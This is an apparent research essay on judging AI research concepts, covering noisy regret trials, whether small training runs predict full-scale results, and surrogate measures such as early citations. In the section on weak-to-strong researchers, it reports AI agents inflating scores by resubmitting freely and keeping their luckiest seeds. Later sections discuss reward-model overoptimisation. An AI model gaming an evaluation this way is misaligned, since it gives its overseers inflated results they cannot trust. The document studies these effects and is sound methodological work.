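Suppose the true gains of the 16 changes, in thousandths of a bit per byte, are 14, 11, 9, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −4, −6, −9, −15 and −22. The invented results might be:

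| | Gains of the three picks | Best gain | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student taught the concept | 11, 5, −1 | 11 | 3 |
| Student taught random examples | 9, 3, −2 | 9 | 5 |
| Random choice, on average | | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The concept lowers regret by 2. The researchers can find this difference by running only the six picks instead of all 16 changes, because the best gain in the whole group appears in both regrets and cancels in the subtraction. Running the rest would show how much room for improvement remains.

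Real results would be noisier because each run starts from a seed, a number that determines random choices such as the network's initial weights. When Wang and colleagues trained unchanged recipes with three different seeds, the scores typically varied by 3 to 6 thousandths. If the typical variation is 5 thousandths, a single run of each change would rank the 9-thousandths change above the 11-thousandths change about 39% of the time.

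Choosing the best of several noisy results also makes that result look better than it is. If all 16 changes were useless, the best of 16 single runs would still appear to gain about 9 thousandths. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures this exaggeration as the difference between a chosen version's accuracy on the examples used to choose it and its accuracy on new ones. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much results vary between seeds. It then reruns the best candidates with new seeds and counts an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation.

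The concept trial could follow the same procedure. The researchers would run each of the six picks once, choose the best from each student, and run those two with four fresh seeds each. Only the fresh runs would count towards the result. Each fresh run should also use a newly written program, given what Ning and colleagues found about implementations.

One group of 16 isn't enough to answer the question. In groups like the invented one, the difference between two students' best picks would typically vary by about 8 thousandths, mostly because of luck in which changes they choose. Detecting an average difference of 2 thousandths would take 7.85 × 8² / 2² ≈ 126 groups by the earlier sample-size formula, or 1,764 runs at 14 runs per group. In the cheapest of the six environments that train models from scratch, a run averages about 18 GPU-hours, so the trial would cost roughly $95,000 at $3 per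 GPU-hour.

This is probably optimistic, because records from other environments, which contain far more information than one concept, lowered Claude Opus 5's average regret by only 1.3 thousandths. Detecting a difference that small would take about 300 groups and $220,000. A weaker student might improve more. Even so, the trial is affordable for a large laboratory and could finish within weeks.

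If the concept passed, it would be useful for choosing changes of this kind, but its name could still be wrong. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one can learn, from a few measurements, what each part of a computer workflow contributes. A statistical method found the best configuration in 15 of 22 cases, but in 13 of those 15 it misjudged the effect of at least one part by more than 10% of the range of possible scores. A student could likewise pick good changes because the examples taught it something other than what the researchers think the concept means.

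### From predicted gains to an extracted concept

These experiment-based studies tested whole models, not concepts extracted from a model's activations. The models take a description of a change and output a prediction, a preference or a new proposal. McCoubrey and colleagues did extract features, but compared them only with citations and measures of journal standing, so extracted features still need to be tested against experimental results.

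Researchers could reasonably start with the model that Foster and colleagues used to guide their agent, because its weights are public. They could look for directions in its activations that distinguish the changes it prefers, then remove one direction at a time and see whether its choices lead to higher regret. They could first test this on existing records, without any new runs, as long as those records weren't used to find the concept. A concept that passed could go on to the teaching trial.

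A language model predicts gains much better after reading records of past experiments, so researchers could also look for concepts by comparing its activations for the same proposal with and without those records. The difference might contain a general idea about which changes work, or only a memory of similar changes, which would be useful for prediction but people wouldn't learn much from it. Testing the direction defined by this difference in an environment that the records didn't cover would help distinguish the two.

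### Questions without a score

The main objection to this approach is that it covers only questions whose answers can be scored. An experiment can show which of two methods predicts text better, but not whether predicting text better is the right goal, or whether a new theory explains why a method works. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they rewarded only effectiveness, not other qualities such as how novel or interesting an idea is.

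Defenders can reply that much of AI research does have a score. Wen and colleagues found thousands of scored pairs of ideas in conference papers, and the nine environments of Wang and colleagues range from training methods to the speed of finished models. This reply is convincing for a concept about which method to try next. But Wen and colleagues first discarded papers that were not mainly experimental, such as those that aimed to rethink or understand a topic, so their collection doesn't show that scored questions are the most important ones.

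The choice of score can also decide whether a concept passes. A method that removes a hand-tuned step might predict text no better than the carefully tuned old method, and so have a gain of zero, even though it saves the work of tuning. A trial could measure this saving by giving both methods the same total budget and counting the old method's tuning runs as part of its budget. The researchers would have to think of this before the trial, which is harder when nobody yet knows what the concept is good for.

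## Whether small-scale results hold at full scale

A laboratory about to train a very large model has little use for a change that improves only small ones. The case for small experiments therefore depends on how often the option that does better in small runs also does better in large ones. Researchers have measured this for training data, optimisers and architectures, although their "large" models usually have only about a billion parameters. Research world models like those Wang and colleagues tested learn from records of small runs, so any mismatch between small and large runs would carry over to their predictions.

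### Choosing training data

The most extensive evidence comes from Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 language models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and 3 random seeds. A data recipe is a way of assembling training text. Some recipes drew on different web collections, some removed duplicates more strictly, and some kept only pages that a filter rated highly.

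The researchers ranked the recipes by averaging the scores of the three largest models trained on each one across ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They calculated decision accuracy as the share of the 300 pairs of recipes for which smaller models' scores gave the same winner. Decision accuracy was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same amount.

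The average hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How well small runs pick the better recipe |
| --- | --- |
| ARC Easy (school science) | Reliably, even with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Well, with much less compute than HellaSwag needs |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | Poorly below a certain amount of compute, then steadily better |
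| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | Unreliably at every size |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | No better than chance, except with partly trained billion-parameter models |

How small models are scored also matters. A small model may fail every problem on a coding benchmark, so its number of correct answers can't be used to compare training data. But it may still give the correct program a higher probability after training on one recipe than on another. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by these probabilities, decision accuracy rose above 80% for MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and two coding benchmarks. This took only 0.01% of the compute for a full-size model, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. For two mathematics benchmarks, decision accuracy stayed close to chance with either kind of score.

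Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key. For some recipes, the scores of billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. At a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing three-run averages would misrank two recipes that truly differ by 1 point about 27% of the time.

The researchers also fitted curves to the results from several sizes and extrapolated them to a billion parameters. None of the eight versions they tried beat ranking the data recipes at a single size with the same compute. A ranking at one size can't predict that one recipe will overtake another as models grow, so its success suggests that such overtaking is fairly uncommon. The fitted curves often crossed, but random variation made it hard to tell which crossings were real.

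### Settings that reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues trained all models of a given size with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the comparison unfair, because a company tunes the settings of its final model to suit the data it has chosen. The goal should be to find the data recipe that does best when each recipe is trained with its own best settings.

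The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, was the setting that mattered most. In one test, the researchers compared a popular web dataset with a version from which they had removed more repeated text. A model with 125 million parameters did better when trained on the original at one learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result.

They then ranked 23 recipes using small models, and again using larger models that they tuned separately for each recipe. With standard learning rates for the small models, the rank correlation between the two orderings was below 0.75. With learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three small models they tried. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these correlations correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. When the researchers used standard rates and carried forward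 only the few recipes that looked best, the final model's validation loss (its error on new text) could be more than 0.25 higher than with the best recipe.

A calculation for a single training step shows how the learning rate can reverse a ranking. The change in the error on new text is approximately

change = −η*a* + ½η²*h*

Here η is the learning rate, and *a* measures how well the step that suits the training text also suits the new text. The curvature term *h* measures how quickly this benefit disappears as the step gets longer. Suppose recipe A has *a* = 1 and *h* = 8, while recipe B has *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the error by 0.0096, compared with 0.0079 for B. At 0.1, B looks better because it lowers the error by 0.07, compared with 0.06 for A.

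At a very low learning rate, the ranking depends almost entirely on *a*, which reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text. That ranking tends to stay the same across model sizes. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified type of network. For language models, the evidence is experimental and covers only models of up to a billion parameters.

Testing at low learning rates probably wouldn't help to check a concept about training methods. A better optimiser is supposed to make training work well at practical learning rates, so a test that avoids those rates would miss much of the optimiser's value. The alternative is to tune each option properly, and small models need more tuning than large ones.

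Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using many combinations of settings. They tested whether they could use the smaller models to estimate how error falls as models grow. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, their estimates of this trend were unreliable. With 64, the trend was visible but gave weak forecasts, and with 256 it was accurate.

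At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one good combination, a researcher would have to try about 37 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. This is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one processor. But a researcher who skips this tuning may mistake a lucky combination for a good idea.

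### Methods that AI agents found on small models

Ranking existing options is easier than finding a new method that still works elsewhere. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine AI agents at Anthropic an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

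gap recovered = (student's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some also retrained many times with new seeds and kept the luckiest result.

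The agents had developed their methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse for code.

A third test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based partly on how strongly the untrained strong model prefers one answer over the other. It had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, but in this test it gained 0.5 points, which is within the range of random variation.

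Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with. The test changed the model, the data and the training system together, so it doesn't show that size caused the failure.

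A follow-up had better results over smaller increases in model size. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each behaviour, the selected method kept its benefit on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, but a laboratory that experiments on models with 100 million parameters and deploys one with 100 billion needs results that hold across a thousandfold increase.

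### Gains that shrink or grow with size

Optimisers are a good test of whether a benefit holds as models grow, because researchers have measured the same ones at several sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, the standard choice, and expressed each benefit as a speedup. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach the error that another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

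Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. But tuning just the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed, so some of the new optimisers had been compared with a poorly tuned AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup was about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Wen, Hall and colleagues extrapolated this trend and predicted that Muon, one of the fastest optimisers at small scale, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

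Later work suggests that the loss of advantage in larger models may come from poorly chosen settings rather than from the idea itself. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for adjusting the learning rate as models grow and combined them with a rule for weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. With these rules, the speedups of Muon and two similar optimisers stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but without them the speedups disappeared quickly. They point out that a 2% change in error can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute, so slightly wrong settings can hide the whole advantage of a better optimiser.

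*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the first study, also links the shrinking gains to the usual form of weight decay. Its alternative holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. With it, Muon was 20–30% more efficient than the usual approach on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, so the forecast for 7 billion looks doubtful. Kimi K2's developers trained that trillion-parameter model with a variant of Muon, which shows that the idea works at that size but not how much faster it is than AdamW.

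Other gains grow with size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an error typical of very small models, and 29 times less to reach a lower error. By extrapolation, it needed about 77 times less at the amounts of compute common in 2017. Someone who compared the two only in tiny runs would have seen an improvement but badly underestimated it at larger scale.

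They estimate that the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their own Transformers, which had at most 29 million parameters. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow its gap with the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If so, the historical record may overstate how often good ideas get better with scale.

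Small runs also led researchers to a false conclusion about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, model size should increase much faster than the amount of training text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error to the small size of the models, the way parameters were counted and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Lourie and colleagues add that developers who followed the advice trained their early language models on too little text. Small experiments had supported the research concept "prefer a bigger model to more data", which misled people for about two years.

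### A true concept about small models

A decision accuracy of 80% means that small runs pick the wrong winner in one pair out of five. They can still show whether a concept helps across many pairs, provided their mistakes have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose changes that have the concept win 55% of comparisons at full scale. In small runs, they will win 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 53% of comparisons. Detecting this smaller effect takes about 2,180 pairs, instead of the 785 needed at full scale.

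However, the mistakes may favour or count against a particular concept. If a concept wins 60% of comparisons in small runs, and 20% of the results would be reversed at full scale, its true win rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Researchers who try many concepts and keep those that do best in small runs will tend to pick ones that the mistakes favour.

The concept "the method removes a hand-tuned step" could easily be useful only for small models. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are more sensitive to their settings, so a method that needs less tuning should help them more than it helps large models. A trial on small models might correctly find that the concept leads to better choices there, but that result would not hold for large models.

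Testing at three or more sizes can separate these cases. In an invented example, researchers measure how much better the changes chosen with each concept are than changes chosen without it, in thousandths of a bit per byte. They then fit a straight line to the three results, treating each quadrupling of the model's size as one step, and extend it two steps beyond the largest model:

| Concept | 25 million parameters | 100 million | 400 million | Forecast for 6.4 billion |
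| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes a hand-tuned step | 9 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Uses cleaner training text | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Builds in fewer assumptions about language | −1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

At 25 million parameters, removing a hand-tuned step looks like the best concept and building in fewer assumptions looks harmful. In the forecast for full scale, however, building in fewer assumptions ranks above removing a hand-tuned step.

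The forecast is much less certain than the measurements. If each measurement has a standard error of 1, the forecast has a standard error of 2.2, so the first concept's gain at 6.4 billion could plausibly be anywhere from about −7 to 1. If the trend continues, we can conclude that most of the benefit will disappear, but not that the concept will do harm. The trend may also change. In *DataDecide*, extrapolation did not improve the choice of data recipes, so it is safer to use the line to see whether a gain is shrinking, steady or growing than to predict its exact size.

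Adding a fourth model size, at 1.6 billion parameters, would reduce the forecast's standard error from 2.2 to 1.2. It would also raise the compute for one run at each size from about 0.4% to 6.7% of that for a single run at 6.4 billion parameters. These percentages assume that the training text grows in proportion to the model, so each quadrupling of model size multiplies the compute by 16.

A trial needs far more than one run per size, though. The earlier trial of a single concept required 1,764 runs and cost about $95,000, and repeating all of it with models 4 and 16 times as large would add about $26 million. Researchers could instead run the full trial on the smallest models and repeat only a sample of the choices on larger ones, which would reveal a large change in the benefit with size but not a subtle one. The sample should be random. Choices picked for large gains in their first runs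 would tend to do worse in new runs at any size, so the benefit could appear to shrink as models grow even if size had no effect.

They would also have to tune the settings at each size, because Muon would have looked like the first concept in the table with poorly tuned settings and like the second with well-tuned ones.

### Which decisions suit small runs

Small runs are a good guide to training data if the benchmark responds to differences between small models. They also seem reliable for minor changes to an architecture. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of a modern Transformer with their early versions, including the activation function and the way it represents word order. As compute increased, the old and new versions improved at nearly the same rate, so the newer parts gave about the same benefit across the sizes tested.

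Small runs can even settle some questions where the answer depends on model size. Researchers took years to agree on whether a Transformer should normalise its activations before or after each main block of computation. Lourie and colleagues tracked how the two options compared across sizes of small, carefully tuned models. They found that normalising before the block works better as models grow, which is the answer the field had reached.

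Small runs are less reliable for predicting some skills. On the two mathematics benchmarks that Magnusson and colleagues tried, small runs predicted which recipes would lead billion-parameter models to give correct answers a higher probability, with a decision accuracy above 80%, but not which recipes would lead to more correct answers. Changes that reduce a model's error on text also don't always improve a particular skill predictably. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

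Small runs are also a poor guide to methods that depend on a large model's existing abilities. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but might work on more capable ones. A concept that favoured such ideas would fail a small trial even if it were valuable. Testing at three small sizes might not reveal its value, because the benefit could stay at zero until the model is capable enough.

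For these methods, researchers may have to experiment on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues did this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. An agent tried more than 50 sets of training data on this model in about 60 hours. The best set raised its score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That set contained only about 2,400 examples, so each attempt took far less compute than training a model from scratch. Researchers could therefore test a concept about this kind of further training at full size, but usually not one about how to train the original model.

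## When an early measure can stand in for long-term research value

A laboratory that picks a method from small training runs is using an early result to predict a later one. So is someone who counts a paper's citations after two years or asks an expert to rate a proposal. Statisticians call an early measurement a surrogate when it replaces a later outcome that is hard to observe. They have studied surrogates mostly in medicine, where a trial that measures blood pressure can finish years before one that counts heart attacks.

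### Prentice's condition

A surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the outcome too. The main condition is that among patients with the same surrogate measurements, those who received the treatment and those who did not have the same risk of the final outcome:

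P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Here *W* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the late outcome. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome. In effect, the treatment must influence the outcome only through the surrogate. Tumour shrinkage, for example, isn't a valid surrogate for survival if a cancer drug has life-threatening side effects, because patients whose tumours shrank equally would live for different lengths of time depending on whether they took the drug.

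For a research concept, *W* could be whether a team uses the concept to choose its projects, *S* a project's citations after two years, and *Y* its long-term value. The condition then requires that projects with equal early citations have the same long-term value on average, whether or not the team used the concept to choose them.

Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that citations are a good surrogate for one research concept's long-term value doesn't show that they are a good surrogate for another's.

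### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use Prentice's condition to estimate long-term effects from several early measurements at once. They need a recent experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements, and a set of older records that includes the early measurements and the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the older records for people with early measurements *s* and background characteristics *x*:

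index(*s*, *x*) = average of *Y* in the older records where *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

The estimate is correct if the experimenters assigned the treatment at random, Prentice's condition holds, and the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues call the last assumption comparability.

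They tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, with nine years of employment records. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They then set aside Riverside's later outcomes, built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. This gave an estimate of 6.1 points.

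The result depended heavily on the number of quarters. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the real effect faded. Athey and colleagues knew the late outcomes, so they could see that six quarters were enough. Without those outcomes, no one could have known this, because the assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone.

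The researchers used the late outcomes to test the assumptions, and six quarters of data passed the test of Prentice's condition but failed the test of comparability. Employment was about 1.1 points lower among people in Riverside than among similar people elsewhere. This gap does little harm if it is the same with and without training, because it then cancels in the subtraction. But much of the method's precision comes from its assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the six quarters of data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points.

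Prentice's condition is so strict that *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of surrogate measures, calls it "probably unrealistic". But it doesn't have to hold exactly. Suppose that, among people with the same early measurements, the treatment changes the late outcome by at most *c*. If the other assumptions hold, Athey and colleagues' results imply that the estimated effect is wrong by at most *c*, so an estimated gain larger than *c* has the right sign, apart from sampling error.

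### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can be misleading about the direction of a treatment's effect. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, but the treatment lowers the outcome.

In an invented example, 100 research teams write one paper each. Another 100 similar teams first learn a concept from a model trained to predict citations, and the concept leads many of them to write surveys. For simplicity, the example measures value by the number of new results.

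| | Without the concept | With the concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys (50 citations, no new results) | 10 | 40 |
| Strong studies (50 citations, 3 new results) | 30 | 20 |
| Ordinary studies (10 citations, 1 new result in every 4 papers) | 60 | 40 |
| Average citations per paper | 26 | 34 |
| Total new results | 105 | 70 |

The concept raises citations by about 30% and lowers the number of new results by a third. Yet papers with more citations contain more new results, both with and without the concept. Without the concept, papers with 50 citations contain 2.25 new results on average, and papers with 10 citations contain 0.25. With the concept, the averages are 1 and 0.25.

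An index built from the first group would predict 60 × 2.25 + 40 × 0.25 = 145 new results for the second. The concept would seem to add 40 results when it actually reduces the total by 35. Prentice's condition fails because highly cited papers contain fewer new results when teams use the concept. The difference, 1.25 results per paper, is *c* in the previous calculation. It is much larger than the predicted gain of 0.4 per paper, so the index can't establish even the direction of the effect.

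*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* lists conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes in both groups, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and the treatment must not worsen the outcome among people with the same surrogate value. The example violates only the last condition.

In a well-known medical case, doctors expected drugs for irregular heartbeats to save lives because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), 755 such patients received one of two drugs and 743 received a placebo. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, the trial ended early, after an average of 10 months, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk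 of death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* presents these drugs as a notable example of the surrogate paradox.

An index can also mislead even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measures. Famous research groups may attract early citations and have the money to develop their ideas. Early citations would then predict later success partly because both reflect the group's resources, and a concept that raised citations without adding resources would achieve less than the index predicted. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same problem for online services, where it makes estimates of long-term effects too high.

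In at least one field, early effects seem to reverse only rarely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, which often test a change for a few weeks to predict its effect months later. Most participants thought that effects seldom change direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

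This is only mildly reassuring for research. Netflix waited two months, not ten years, and citation counts are less like research value than one month's viewing is like the next's. The reversals that platforms did see also often involved content quality. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more after three months. A concept that favours valuable but unfashionable research could easily follow the same pattern, with fewer citations at first and more value later.

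### What selection does to a surrogate

A surrogate is less informative among the ideas it was used to select. Suppose a surrogate has a correlation of 0.5 with research value and both follow bell curves. Among the 10% of ideas with the highest surrogate scores, the correlation is only 0.23, and among the top 1% it is 0.18. The scores in these groups are close together, so the differences between them are a weak guide to which ideas are more valuable.

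Selection still helps in this example. The top 10% of ideas by surrogate score have an average value 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. But their average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the scores overstate their value.

The problem gets worse when people create new ideas to score well. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where one participant gave an example from online services. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company might send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more likely to stay. Research teams could similarly raise their early citations by writing surveys or adding fashionable terms to their abstracts.

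Gao and colleagues measured this effect in reward models in 2022. They treated one reward model as the true standard, trained others to imitate its preferences, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. As the language model's answers moved further from what it had originally produced, their score from the true standard rose at first and then stalled or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the benefit depends on the amount of data. They model true scores as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that

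average gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, *M* is the number of comparisons available to train the reward model, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. *K* measures how far optimisation moves the model from its original behaviour. Picking the best of *N* answers gives a *K* of about log *N* − 1 when *N* is large.

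If *p* is 1%, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5 standard deviations, however many answers the model chooses from. A million comparisons raise the limit only to 4.5. Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula of this form accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the gains.

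The true standard in these experiments was still a model's score, and the training comparisons were generated from that same score. If a research-value model were trained on citations, more labels wouldn't remove the difference between citations and value.

Tong et al. and Kale et al. limited *K* by penalising their idea generators for moving far from the original models. But without a measure of the ideas' real value, nobody can tell whether the penalty stopped training before the point where that value begins to fall.

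### Several surrogates together

Defenders of surrogates can reply that these problems mainly affect people who rely on a single measure. In the example with surveys, recording whether each paper is a survey would be enough. The index would then be 0 for surveys, 3 for other papers with 50 citations and 0.25 for papers with 10. It would correctly predict 20 × 3 + 40 × 0.25 = 70 new results for the teams that learned the concept.

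Athey and colleagues make the same argument about advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative but not when they are clickbait. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second measure would probably reduce the error.

This works only if someone measures whatever the concept changes. Kale and colleagues removed about 32,000 surveys and reviews from their data, since such papers mostly summarise earlier work. But a concept could raise citations in other ways, such as by favouring papers that release a popular dataset. Knowing what to measure is particularly hard when nobody yet understands the concept. The workshop participants also found it hard to improve on a simple early version of the outcome they cared about, and distrusted complicated indices they couldn't explain.

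A more cautious method gives a surrogate less weight when it might mislead. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so trial data are compatible with many different effects on individuals. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, choose the weight that performs best in the worst case they consider plausible. If the surrogate might point the wrong way, its weight shrinks towards zero. This loses some accuracy when the surrogate is good. The method still needs a trial that recorded the late outcome.

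### Checking against outcomes as they arrive

Researchers can also keep comparing the surrogate with long-term outcomes as they become available. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with a surrogate index for revenue over 18 months. From the second month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over the full period. Targeting based only on revenue from the first months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

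A surrogate that passes one check may not stay valid. Sigerson and colleagues report that an index can go out of date as people test different kinds of changes. An index of early research success would likewise need updating once teams started using a concept to choose their projects, as Lin and colleagues' research world model did.

These comparisons can make early effects seem to predict late ones across trials, even when none of the concepts has any effect. In some trials, the better teams will happen to be in the group that learns the concept, and that group will have both more early citations and more late successes. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting the teams in each trial into two halves, then comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

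Missing outcomes are harder to handle. Platforms usually end a test quickly when a change looks harmful, so they have little evidence on whether bad early results predict bad later ones. Funders and researchers also abandon projects that start badly, including some that might have recovered.

### An outcome kept out of selection

It also helps to reserve one outcome that plays no part in choosing concepts or ideas. For example, researchers could choose ideas by predicted citations and later check whether other groups can get the methods to work. If the chosen ideas are only good at attracting citations, this check should reveal it. But once people start choosing ideas by their predicted results on the reserved outcome, it becomes another surrogate.

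The check should include some ideas that scored poorly. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with the usual 80% probability takes about 29 randomly chosen projects. If researchers follow up only the top-scoring 10%, the correlation within that group is 0.23, and detecting it takes about 145 projects. A random sample therefore needs about a fifth as many projects, but someone has to fund some that look unpromising.

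### What each substitute would have to show

Anyone who defends a surrogate for research value has to name the long-term outcome it is supposed to predict, because nobody can test Prentice's condition without one.

Someone who relies on early citations to judge a concept could test that measure on papers from around 2005. If early citations are a good stand-in for long-term value, then among papers of the same type and field with equal citations after five years, those with the concept should have proved as useful by now as those without it. A paper could count as useful if other groups still use its method. Total citations would be a poor measure of usefulness, because the test would then show only that early citations predict later ones. The same test would work for journal tiers and benchmark results.

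If expert ratings can stand in for long-term research value, proposals with equal ratings should do equally well when carried out, whether or not they include the concept. Experts' ratings of ideas about prompting failed a similar test, because an AI system's ideas got lower final scores than people's ideas with the same initial rating.

Researchers who rely on teaching experiments have to show that students who learn a concept later choose better projects, as judged by a standard that doesn't come from the research-value model. Researchers who combine several kinds of evidence should fix the rule for combining them before testing it on new concepts. The test should include concepts that the rule rejects, because otherwise it would miss good ones that were wrongly rejected.

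For small experiments to stand in for full-scale ones, changes with equal gains in small runs should also have equal gains at full scale, whether or not they use the concept. This could easily fail, because some benefits shrink as models grow. A laboratory could test it by running a random sample of changes with and without the concept on the largest models it can afford. Suppose small runs predict that a concept will improve a model by 5 thousandths of a bit per byte. If, among changes that did equally well in small runs, those with and without the concept differ at full scale by at most 2 thousandths, the concept still helps. If they differ by as much as 8 thousandths, the small runs can't show whether it helps or harms.
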